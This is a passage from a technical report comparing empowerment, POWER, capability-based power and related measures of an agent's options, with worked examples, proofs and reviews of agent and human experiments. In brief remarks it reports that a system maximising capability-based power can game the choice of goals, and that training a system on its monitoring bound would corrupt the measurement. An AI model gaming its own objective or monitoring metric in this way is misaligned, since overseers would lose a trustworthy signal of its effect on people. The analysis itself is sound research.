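Without jolts, both scores grow without limit as the sensor gets sharper, but the gap between them settles at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the states can still be meaningfully compared. With jolts, a perfect sensor gives the two states equal scores, as before, and a very coarse one gives them nearly equal scores because it detects almost nothing in either state. The gap is largest at an intermediate resolution, so an agent that follows differences in empowerment depends on someone having chosen a suitable M.

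Engineers can in principle determine M by measuring the accuracy of the agent's sensors, which makes it less arbitrary than Kappen's missing reference process. But Tiomkin and colleagues use a standard Gaussian rather than the error of any particular sensor. Salge and colleagues likewise say they chose their limit on effort, a cap on the average square of the actions, because it makes the problem solvable. They expect realistic robots to need other limits.

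### Estimating probabilities from samples

Programs usually work with samples, which adds another choice of resolution. Suppose a program presses each of the four buttons in the roulette room once. With probability 0.67, the ball lands in a different pocket each time. A naive estimate then treats each button as having its own outcome, and gives an empowerment of 2 bits instead of 0 (computed here). Salge and colleagues point out that dividing continuous outcomes into too many bins has the same effect, and that every state can then seem to have the maximum score. Merging outcomes first can therefore make the estimate more accurate, although it can never raise the true empowerment.

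The exact path probabilities give no force, so how Wissner-Gross and Freer estimated them matters for Kappen's objection. Their paper mentions sampling random futures but leaves the details of the calculation to a supplement.

A programmer's attempt to reimplement the particle-in-a-box experiment of Wissner-Gross and Freer, which cites pages of the supplement, gives an indirect clue to the original method. The program generates random walks and estimates how likely each end point is from how densely the end points cluster, which merges all routes to the same place. In the corridor whose end cells have only one exit, recording only the end point of two steps changes the scores from 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 bits to 1, 0.81, 1.5, 0.81 and 1 (computed here). In a box, recording only the final position would make the walls matter, for the same reason that recording only the positions along a path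 does. But the programmer reports that the code does not reproduce the experiment reliably and that its arrow points the wrong way, so it is weak evidence about the original method.

Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, give a full derivation, which they describe as adapted and simplified from the 2013 paper. To estimate the probability of a path, they generate N random walks and assume that all the paths near a sampled walk are equally likely. The probability of walk n is then 1/(NΩₙ), where Ωₙ is the volume it explores, and they approximate Ωₙ by the average squared distance of the walk's points from their mean position. The estimated force is proportional to the average over walks of

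fₙ(0) ln(Ωₙ / average Ω),

where fₙ(0) is the initial jolt of walk n.

Two walks can have opposite initial jolts of size 1 and the same jolts afterwards. If the left one runs into an obstacle and has Ω = 1, while the right one stays clear and has Ω = 4, their contributions add up to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 towards the right. With the exact probabilities, the contributions would cancel (computed here).

An estimate of this kind could explain the 2013 results, although Wissner-Gross and Freer may have used another method. If they used a similar one, their simulations measured room to move, at a resolution set by the estimator, and are not evidence about path entropy as defined.

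## Do options count if no goal needs them?

Irrelevant coins lower an agent's POWER but not its empowerment, because only POWER is defined using goals. Empowerment counts any difference between outcomes that the agent can cause and perceive, even if no goal could depend on which outcome occurs. The two measures must still agree on one kind of comparison, which shows where goals start to matter.

### When one room can imitate another

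Each button in a room has a probability distribution over outcomes, and an agent that picks buttons at random can produce any mixture of these distributions. For example, an agent at the reliable four-way switchboard can imitate button 1 of the faulty one by tossing a coin to choose between the buttons for red and green. If an agent acts only once and can produce every distribution in one room that it could produce in another, the first room scores at least as high as the second on both empowerment and POWER.

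For any reward function, the expected reward of a mixture is the average of the expected rewards of its parts, so the best button in the richer room is at least as good as any button in the poorer room. Because this holds for every reward function, POWER, which averages over them, is at least as high in the richer room.

The proof for empowerment uses relative entropy, D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)], which measures how far a distribution p lies from a reference distribution q and is never negative. Let pₐ be the outcome distribution of action a, and let p_Y be the overall outcome distribution when the agent chooses actions with probabilities p(a). Then for any q,

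I(A;Y) = Σ p(a) D(pₐ‖q) − D(p_Y‖q).

The mutual information is therefore never more than the greatest D(pₐ‖q), whichever q one picks. The two are equal if the agent uses the best input probabilities and q is the outcome distribution that results. If some action were farther from this q than the average, the agent could increase the mutual information by choosing that action more often. So

C = min over q of [max over a of D(pₐ‖q)].

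Capacity is the distance from a reference q to the farthest action, with q chosen to make that distance as small as possible. A mixture of actions is never farther from q than the farthest action in it. The poorer room's actions are mixtures of the richer room's, so for every q its greatest distance is at most the richer room's, and its capacity is also at most the richer room's. On both four-way switchboards, the best q gives each lamp probability ¼. Every button is 2 bits from this q on the reliable board and 1 bit from it on the faulty one (worked out here).

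Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, proves that one communication channel can imitate another in this way exactly when it does at least as well on every decoding task. In such a task, a sender draws a message and chooses an input, and succeeds if a fixed rule reads the right message from the output. The message plays the role of a goal, and the best chance of success is an average optimal value (this correspondence is this report's own derivation). If neither of two rooms can imitate the other, some goals favour each room, so no ranking of the two is right for every goal.

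A room with more options can also have no more empowerment than one with fewer. Removing buttons 2 and 4 from the faulty switchboard leaves empowerment at 1 bit, because buttons 1 and 3 already achieve capacity. But POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.617, because button 2 was the best choice for an agent whose two favourite lamps are green and blue. Under independent uniform rewards, losing a button whose effect the others cannot reproduce always lowers POWER (worked out here).

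The guarantee holds only for a single action. The agent can reach the same final distributions with the coin that it sees and may then turn over as with the reliable two-way switch, but its open-loop empowerment with the coin is 0 bits instead of 1.

### Breadth against reliability

Suppose a panel has 256 buttons, each with its own lamp. Half the time, a press lights the right lamp. Otherwise it lights an error lamp, whichever button the agent pressed. This panel and the reliable four-way switchboard can't imitate each other, because the panel offers more lamps and the switchboard never fails. (The calculations in this part were done for this report.)

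The panel has 4 bits of empowerment, because a press reveals all 8 bits of the agent's choice half the time and nothing otherwise. Its POWER is ½ × 256/257 + ½ × ½ ≈ 0.75. The switchboard has 2 bits of empowerment but a POWER of 0.8. The panel ranks higher on empowerment because it offers more options, but lower on POWER because it is less reliable.

If the panel works more than 25% of the time, it has more empowerment than the switchboard, but it has more POWER only if it works more than about 60% of the time. Adding buttons does not help the panel on POWER. With a million buttons that work half the time, its empowerment is about 10 bits, while its POWER stays just below ¾.

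Reliability matters most when the agent has only one try. If the error lamp is temporary and the agent can keep pressing until a lamp lights, the panel's POWER at γ = 0.9 rises to 0.95, compared with 0.8 for the switchboard.

POWER's ranking also depends on what agents want. Under independent uniform rewards, the best of four lamps is worth 0.8 on average, so more lamps can add little. Suppose instead that the switchboard's four lamps are among the panel's 256, and the agent wants exactly one of the 256, each equally likely. The panel delivers that lamp with probability ½ and the switchboard with probability 4/256, or about 0.02, so POWER favours the panel too. The more selective agents are, the more an average over goals favours having many options over reaching a few reliably.

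### Counting the goals within reach

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that combines the logarithm of empowerment with the goals of POWER. They want AI systems to protect people's ability to pursue whatever they might want, without guessing what that is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the measure capability-based power. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), proposed basing an AI system's decisions on such metrics.

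A goal g is a set of states in which the person has what they want. The person's capability C(s, g) is 1 if s is already in that set, and 0 if it is not and nothing more can happen. Otherwise it is

C(s, g) = γ × (average of C(s′, g) over the next states s′).

This is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. The average uses a model of how the person would act if they wanted g, which need not be the best way to act. Capability-based power adds up the capabilities over all the possible goals:

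I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from several requirements. Adding a goal that nobody can reach must not change the score, and delaying every goal equally must not change how situations rank. The combined score of two unconnected situations must equal the sum of their separate scores, which produces the logarithm. The score must also favor reliability, so it must rise when some capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This requires the exponent ζ (zeta) to be greater than 1. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. A person who can reach any of k goals with certainty has a score of log₂ k bits.

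They recommend ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. If each of k goals comes about with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. At ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, the negative of the score for full control. This symmetry isn't evidence that people weigh reliability against breadth this way.

The table treats each outcome as a goal, including the error lamp, and assumes that the agent always presses the best button (computed here).

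| Situation | Empowerment | POWER | Capability-based power, ζ = 1 | Capability-based power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable four-way switchboard | 2 | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| Roulette room | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −4 |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Reliable two-way switch | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 256-button panel that works half the time | 4 | 0.75 | 7.01 | 6.01 |

At ζ = 2, the measure ranks the reliable two-way switch above the faulty switchboard, unlike empowerment and POWER. But it also ranks the panel far above the reliable four-way switchboard. Greater reliability guarantees a higher score only when total capability is the same, and the panel's total is 128.5 against the switchboard's 4. At ζ = 2, four certain goals are worth as much as 16 goals that the agent attains half the time. The reliable switchboard ranks first only if ζ is above about 6.

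In one-step situations with a fully rational agent, Heitzig and Potham prove that capability-based power at ζ = 1 is never lower than empowerment. For each outcome, they take the highest probability with which the agent can bring it about, and let Z be the sum of these probabilities. Dividing each probability by Z gives a distribution q, which serves as the reference distribution in the formula for capacity above. No action gives an outcome more than Z times its probability under q, so no action lies farther than log₂ Z from q. Capacity is therefore at most log₂ Z, which is the capability-based power at ζ = 1.

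The guarantee fails for people who make mistakes, because capability-based power accounts for mistakes and empowerment doesn't. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person choosing from a menu picks the wrong item more often as the menu grows. Suppose the person is 21 times as likely to pick the intended item as any particular other item. At ζ = 2, the person's capability-based power is 1.61 bits with 4 items, 2.46 with 20 and 0.87 with 200. Empowerment rises from 2 bits to 4.32 and then 7.64 (computed here).

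### What the outcome reveals about the goal

Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues connect capability-based power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. A person has one of N goals, and an observer who considers all N equally likely watches the resulting sequence of states, the trajectory ξ. Goal revelation is I(G; ξ), the number of bits the observer learns about the goal G from the trajectory. It is zero if the person acts the same way whatever they want, and it can't exceed log₂ N, however complicated the world is.

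Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from capability ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to trajectory ≤ empowerment.

The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions. The last inequality holds because empowerment here is closed-loop and covers the whole trajectory, so it is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, including the person's actual behaviour.

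The floor comes from a guessing game. Suppose no trajectory satisfies more than one goal. The observer sees which goal the trajectory satisfied and guesses that the person wanted it. The guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, which on average is at least 2^I/N of the time, where I is the capability-based power. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are wrong with probability at most e = 1 − 2^I/N. The result is

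floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The floor is zero if the person succeeds no more often than chance.

The table applies the theorem to single presses, with every lamp or pocket except the panel's error lamp as a goal. It assumes ζ = 1 and a person who always presses the button for the lamp they want. Under these assumptions, directed information equals goal revelation (computed here).

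| Situation | Goals | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable four-way switchboard | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | 4 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| Roulette room | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256-button panel that works half the time | 256 | 3.00 | 4 | 4 |

Real goals often overlap, as when one meal satisfies a wish for hot food and a wish for cheap food. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound from two averages: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many goals a typical trajectory satisfies. Suppose there are 100 goals, a typical trajectory satisfies five, and people succeed 90% of the time. The trajectory must then reveal at least 3.43 of the 6.64 bits (computed here). Anyone with records of people's goals and results could estimate both averages. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the bound to monitor a system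 but warn against training the system on it, since that would corrupt the measurement.

### The toggle board and the scrambled interface

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. In the first counterexample from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person stands in a hub with four rooms and a board of seven on-off switches, and can take three steps. The person's goal is to enter one particular room. An assistant can make either the doors or the switches respond, but not both.

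If the switches respond, the person can flip one or wait at each step. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person cannot enter any room. If the doors respond, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That gives 13 trajectories, or about 3.70 bits, and the person can attain every goal. Goal revelation is 0 bits with the switches and 2 bits with the doors. An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the switches.

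The example does not depend on scoring whole trajectories. In three steps the person can reach 64 different settings of the board, so endpoint empowerment is 6 bits with the switches, against log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits with the doors. POWER is also higher with the switches if every combination of location and switch settings has its own independent uniform reward. With unlimited time and γ close to 1, it is 128/129 ≈ 0.99 with the switches and 5/6 ≈ 0.83 with the doors (computed here). It is higher with the doors only if the goals concern the rooms, so averaging over goals does not by itself prevent the mistake.

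The second counterexample is an interface with crossed wires. In the working version, a person with two possible goals achieves the one they want 90% of the time, and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. In the scrambled version, pursuing either goal brings about the other 90% of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both versions, because an observer who knows the wiring can work back to the goal. Scrambling the wires reduces the person's capability for each goal from 0.9 to 0, and the floor from 0.53 bits to 0.

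POWER is also unaffected by the scrambling, because it assumes an agent that knows the wiring. If someone rewires the reliable four-way switchboard so that every button lights the wrong lamp, POWER stays at 0.8. Turner and colleagues' variant for agents that are not optimal does fall. A person who keeps pressing the old button for their favourite lamp always gets one of the other three, and their average reward is (2 − 0.8)/3 = 0.4, less than in the roulette room (computed here). But a person who notices the change can press a different button and get their favourite lamp again, so the rewiring is a serious problem only where people can't find out how the interface works.

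### Fifty thousand random states

Counterexamples don't show how often such cases occur, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person chooses once among eight actions with five possible outcomes, and the program draws each action's outcome probabilities at random. Each outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve theirs.

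The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. Mean empowerment was 0.585 bits, mean goal revelation 0.497 bits and the mean floor 0.274 bits. On average, the trajectory left about 1.8 of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal unresolved. Nearly all of this came from randomness in the outcomes, and 0.14 bits came from different goals that led to the same action.

The program also used Kendall's τ to compare how the scores rank the 50 states in each environment. The value is 1 if two scores order every pair the same way, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

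| Scores compared | Mean Kendall's τ | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% of environments |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.619 | 41.8% of environments |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.581 | not reported |

The same state ranked best on both the floor and goal revelation about half the time, compared with the 2% expected from two unrelated scores over 50 states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this agreement as close to a coin flip, which understates it. On average, the state with the highest floor was also at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

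In these environments, the floor always rises with the average probability of attaining the goal. That average is the POWER of a state if each goal gives a reward of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. The 0.581 in the last row is therefore also the rank correlation between empowerment and POWER for such goals, which means that the two measures order about 79% of pairs the same way (calculated for this report).

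Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their setting favours agreement, since every outcome matters to some goal and nothing is scrambled. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, with τ for empowerment and goal revelation dropping from 0.863 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.700 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. They say that Claude, an AI model, did the derivations and wrote the code under an author's direction. A reader can check the counterexamples by hand, but the simulation results depend on the code, which they have published.

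### Who chooses the goals

A defender of empowerment can reply that the toggle board is worthless only by assumption. If one of the switches controlled the heating, a person who had asked for the doors would regret it. Any measure that refers to goals needs someone to list them or choose a reward distribution, and that person may leave out a goal that later matters. Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment for this situation.

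The ranking in the toggle example depends on which goals are listed. Suppose the list includes seven more goals, one for turning on each switch. The person can then attain seven goals with the switches, which is 2.81 bits of capability-based power, and four with the doors, which is 2 bits (computed here). If only three of the switches are worth listing, the doors still score higher. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept that every score is relative to the chosen goals and that they did not consider others. They also report that a system that maximises capability-based power can game the choice of goals.

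Heitzig and Potham also warn that someone can distort the score by listing many variations of one goal and only one version of another. To avoid the need for a list, they consider a version in which every possible state is a goal. In the toggle example, this version gives 6 bits for the switches and 2.32 for the doors, exactly the endpoint empowerment (computed here). It removes the choice of goals but brings back the problem that the goals were meant to solve.

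Like POWER, this version falls when someone adds irrelevant coins to the states. On the reliable four-way switchboard, one coin lowers capability-based power at ζ = 2 from 2 bits to 1, and ten coins lower it to −8 (computed here).

Empowerment also requires this choice, because choosing the agent's sensors brings in a purpose. With a sensor that detects only the person's location, endpoint empowerment is 0 bits with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors (computed here), so the doors now score higher.

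One can also give some weight to goals that nobody has foreseen. If the person's goal concerns a switch with probability w and a room otherwise, they succeed with probability w when the switches respond and 1 − w when the doors do, so the doors are better when w is below ½ (computed here). Heitzig and Potham similarly suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with a weighted average, with weights that change as the system learns what people want. With such weights, the disagreement about unforeseen goals becomes a question of how likely they are. For a person who has entered many rooms and never needed a switch, w is probably small. A newborn animal or a robot in an unfamiliar building has no such record, so the argument for counting options that no known goal needs is much stronger for them.

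## How agents that follow each measure behave

In the simulated random environments of the previous section, empowerment and a score based on goals ranked most states the same way. Agents that follow different measures may still behave differently, because an agent also needs a rule that turns scores into actions. A few studies have compared such agents in the same world, but none includes an agent that follows average optimal value.

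### Swinging up a pendulum

Tiomkin and colleagues compared three versions of their generalised empowerment on a standard control engineering problem. A pendulum hangs straight down, and the agent can apply a torque of at most 1 newton metre at the pivot. If the pendulum is 1 metre long and weighs 1 kilogram, this torque can hold it only about 6 degrees from hanging. Lifting it to the top takes 19.6 joules, so the agent has to push through a total of at least 19.6 radians, or about three turns (computed here). It therefore has to swing the pendulum back and forth, pushing in the direction it is moving.

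The three scores were ordinary empowerment, the control Lyapunov exponent and "kicked" causal entropic forcing, each with a half-second horizon. All three agents were greedy, picking at every moment the torque that led to the highest score an instant later. None of the scores refers to the upright position.

All three agents swung the pendulum upright and kept it there. The empowerment agent took about 13 seconds and the other two about 10. Each began with the maximum torque, then cut it to a small fraction of that once the pendulum was upright.

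The agents agree because the upright position amplifies any small push. In the pendulum described above, a push at the top moves the pendulum 2.3 times as far in half a second as the same push at the bottom. By then, the extra speed from the push has grown 2.5 times at the top, but has almost vanished at the bottom because the pendulum is at the end of its swing (computed here). For weak pushes, all three scores depend on this amplification. They count different pushes and later states, but the top amplifies all of the pushes.

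This success is not evidence for plain path entropy, because the kicked version excludes variety the agent does not cause. If random jolts to the pivot are equally strong in every state of the pendulum, Kappen's argument implies that plain path entropy is also the same in every state, so an agent that followed it would have no reason to leave the bottom (worked out here).

The pendulum is also a poor test for separating control from mere spread. Under random jolts, the entropy of the pendulum's angle half a second later is 0.71 bits higher starting from the top than from the bottom (computed here), so an agent that maximised only this entropy would favour the top too. The jolts and the agent's pushes both act at the pivot, and the upright position amplifies both. An agent seeking control and an agent seeking spread would behave differently only in a world where noise enters somewhere else,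 like the corridor with a wheel in one corner.

Tiomkin and colleagues report one swing-up for each score, using one starting position and one horizon, so the three-second gap may not reflect a real difference between the scores. They also used ordinary empowerment, but none of the other scores, to balance a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with torque only at the middle joint.

### Wandering or settling down

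Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found much larger differences when they compared their maximum occupancy agent with an empowerment agent and a free-energy agent. The free-energy agent follows active inference, so it chooses actions to make the states it reaches match its preferred distribution of states.

One test world was the grid of four rooms where an agent has to eat to keep moving, this time without a noisy room. The maximum occupancy agent stored up energy, travelled between rooms and visited all 104 cells over 50,000 steps unless the meals were small. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation.

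The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, which means 59,049 action sequences in the open. It went to the middle of a room, from which it could reach many cells, returned to the food when its energy ran low, and then alternated between these two places. The free-energy agent's very slight preference for the food was enough to keep it at a single food source.

In the other world, a cart carried a hinged pole, and the agent died if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The maximum occupancy agent kept swinging the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing. The empowerment agent, which looked 0.6 seconds ahead, kept the pole close to upright with constant small corrections. Its behaviour was random only because of errors in estimating empowerment, and it became more predictable as the estimates became more precise.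 The free-energy agent also avoided large angles. Its preferred states were all those in which it was alive, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world such an agent behaves like one rewarded for surviving.

These results rest largely on maps of visited positions and descriptions of typical behaviour. The researchers also measured the entropy of the states that the free-energy agent visited on the cart at several horizons, and it was lower than the maximum occupancy agent's at every one. They do not give comparable figures for how much of the grid the empowerment agent covered or how long it survived. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023) had described the same contrast in a cart-and-pole world and a grid world in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, but this isn't independent confirmation, since both also worked on the longer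 paper.

### The measure or the action rule?

The agents in these tests differed in how they chose actions as well as in what they measured. The empowerment agent always moved to the next state with the highest score, breaking ties at random. The maximum occupancy agent sampled its actions, with better ones more likely. At its usual settings (α = 1 and β = 0), it takes one action twice as often as another if the discounted future after it is worth one more bit (derived here from the paper's formula). Sampling makes an agent wander more, whatever it is measuring.

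A corridor of five cells shows how much the action rule can matter. At each step, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. Over two steps, it can reach 3, 4, 5, 4 or 3 cells, depending on where it starts, so empowerment is highest in the middle. The value under the maximum occupancy principle is also highest there. In the table, the sampling version of the empowerment agent picks each next cell with a probability proportional to the number of cells it could reach from there. The maximum occupancy agent has γ close to 1. All figures are long-run averages computed for this report.

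| Measure | Action rule | Time in the middle cell | Entropy of position, in bits | Average distance to a random cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step empowerment | Always the best | 100% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Two-step empowerment | Sampling | 32% | 2.19 | 1.46 |
| Maximum occupancy | Always the best | 100% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Maximum occupancy | Sampling | 33% | 2.13 | 1.43 |
| None | All moves equally likely | 23% | 2.30 | 1.54 |

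In the corridor, changing the measure hardly alters the agent's behaviour, but changing the action rule turns an agent that wanders into one that never leaves the middle. The corridor has no food and no death, so it can't show which measure keeps an agent alive. It does show that comparing a greedy agent with a sampling agent can produce the maps in the paper even when the measures rank the same places highest.

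Sampling actions is the exact solution to the maximum occupancy principle's objective, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. Empowerment scores situations but does not specify how to choose actions, so the greedy rule comes from the researchers who use it. The published tests are therefore fair comparisons of two complete methods for choosing actions, but weak evidence about the two measures.

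We could also judge the agents by how far they would have to travel if they suddenly had to go to a randomly chosen cell, as the last column of the table shows. An agent waiting in the middle is 1.2 steps away on average, closer than any of the wandering agents. The empowerment agent in the middle of its room keeps its options open without using them, while the maximum occupancy agent uses them. The empowerment agent's lack of variety is a fault only if variety is the aim.

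### Food that the agent cannot see

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) deals with part of this problem by comparing the same three kinds of agent in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and the agent can store at most 30. The agent can see whether a source holds food only when it is standing there. Elsewhere it relies on a belief, the probability it assigns to each source being full.

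The maximum occupancy agent kept moving between the two food sources. It varied its actions when it had more than about 15 units of energy and headed for food when it had less. The free-energy agent, when it followed its best policy, settled at one source and survived there for a long time. The empowerment agent also went to one source and explored only a little around it.

Staying at a source is safe in this world. A full source empties with probability 0.2 at each step, and an empty one refills with probability 0.2. An agent with 30 units of energy that waits at an empty source starves only if the source stays empty for about 30 steps, which has a probability of roughly 0.001 (computed here). The other source is eight steps away, and if the agent has not seen it for a while, the chance that it holds food is close to ½.

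The empowerment agent's horizon was five steps, so from one food source it could not take the other into account. A horizon of ten steps would have been enough, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that it would take too much computation. The other two agents used a discount rate of 0.99, or roughly 100 steps of lookahead. The empowerment agent's short horizon and greedy rule may therefore explain why it didn't travel, and the test can't separate the effect of either from that of the measure.

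The paper tests every agent under two food conditions. In one, the chance that a source empties is the same wherever the agent is. In the other, a visit is supposed to change that chance. But in the paper's formulas and parameter table, a full source empties with probability 0.2 with or without a visit, which would make the two conditions identical. This may be a misprint, but until this is resolved, the similar results under both conditions are not good evidence that the findings are robust.

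Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made a more careful comparison with the free-energy agent by giving it a sampling rule as well, with a setting d that controls how strongly it favours its best actions. As d rose from 0.5 to 10, the agent's average survival rose from 539 to 4,883 steps, while the entropy of its position fell from 3.9 to 1.0 bits (converted to bits for this report). An agent that spent equal time in all 25 cells would have an entropy of 4.6 bits. At d = 10, the free-energy agent stood on a single food source 99.8% of the time.

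At d = 0.8, the free-energy agent matched the maximum occupancy agent fairly closely in lifespan and in how random its choices were, but the two used the grid differently.

| | Maximum occupancy | Free energy, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between the two sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

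This comparison is the best evidence in these studies that the measure itself, and not just the action rule, affects behaviour. Both agents sampled their actions, looked equally far ahead and were about equally unpredictable from one step to the next, but only one spread its time widely. The other's random choices kept bringing it back to the same place.

The maximum occupancy agent's wandering shortens its life. It survives only as long as the free-energy agent does at d = 0.8, and the free-energy agent's lives are shortest when d is 1 or less. The most cautious free-energy agent survived far longer, for 4,883 steps.

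Mylonas and Moreno-Bote argue that the maximum occupancy agent has no setting to tune, and that it survives and explores without trading one for the other. With β = 0, the weight α indeed doesn't change what the agent does, because it multiplies every value equally (worked out here). But the discount rate γ still affects how much the agent risks now for the sake of later steps. They report results for only one value of γ, so their test doesn't show what trade-off the agent would make at others.

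The free-energy agent's behaviour also depends on the penalty for dying. Its preferences give being dead a probability of one in a million, which implies a penalty of about 1,382, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37. At 1,382, the agent lived much longer but hardly varied its behaviour, and at zero it did better by starving. The penalty of 100 probably made the agent more adventurous than its stated preferences imply, so the gaps in exploration and survival might both have been wider at 1,382.

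### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of the measures would give every agent the same horizon and the same action rule. Because one rule may suit some measures better than others, researchers could run each agent with a greedy rule and a range of sampling rules, then compare agents that survive equally long. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did this with the free-energy agent but not with the empowerment agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also matched lifespans, but for a reward-seeking agent, which took a random action 45% of the time in the grid.

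The agents should also have the same list of actions. Near a wall, the maximum occupancy agent has fewer moves, while the empowerment agent can still try to walk into the wall and stay where it is. Empowerment is the same whether or not these moves are allowed, but the maximum occupancy agent's behaviour changed when Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave it nine actions in every cell where it was alive.

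Choosing a neutral way to judge the results is harder. The entropy of visited states favours the maximum occupancy agent, whose objective is closely related to it. Measuring how well an agent would achieve a goal revealed later favours the agent that maximizes average optimal value, for the same reason. A test could report both, along with survival, so that readers can compare agents on the measure they care about. It should also include a noisy region that agents can avoid, because path entropy and empowerment are most likely to produce different behaviour there.

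### People who explore

In experiments with people, researchers test which measure best predicts who learns or makes progress. They don't have to choose an action rule, because the participants decide for themselves how to act.

Dai and Gopnik, in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, ran two experiments in which participants had to work out causal relationships by interacting with a task. They compared entropy, which they treat as broad, undirected exploration, with empowerment and information gain (how much an action is expected to reduce uncertainty about how the task works). Information gain and empowerment predicted successful learning, but entropy did not.

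A hypothetical box with two levers shows why this pattern is plausible (computed here). Exactly one lever lights a lamp, and the participant doesn't know which. Pulling either lever once reveals the wiring, an information gain of 1 bit. The participant's empowerment is 0 bits before that pull, because each lever is equally likely to light the lamp, and 1 bit afterwards. Someone who keeps pulling levers at random has an action entropy of 1 bit per pull before and after, whether or not they notice anything. Learning a causal structure increases control, so empowerment and information gain rise together, while variety of action alone tracks neither.

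Another experiment gave a different result for entropy. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. Only entropy and empowerment, not information gain, correlated consistently and positively with people's progress in exploring.

The tasks may explain the difference. In Crafter, progress partly consists of doing many different things, so variety is almost part of the result. In a causal puzzle, a participant can do many different things and still not know what causes what. Only empowerment, of the three measures, predicted success in both experiments, but neither result shows that people seek it. A player who has made a pickaxe can do more than one who hasn't, so empowerment would rise with progress whatever the player's motive. To show that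 empowerment drives people, an experiment would have to offer a choice in which more control does not also bring more progress.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating control from variety in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. They report that both children and adults are sensitive to controllability and to variability when they intervene in a causal system. Gopnik is an author of all three studies of people, so other groups still need to test these findings.
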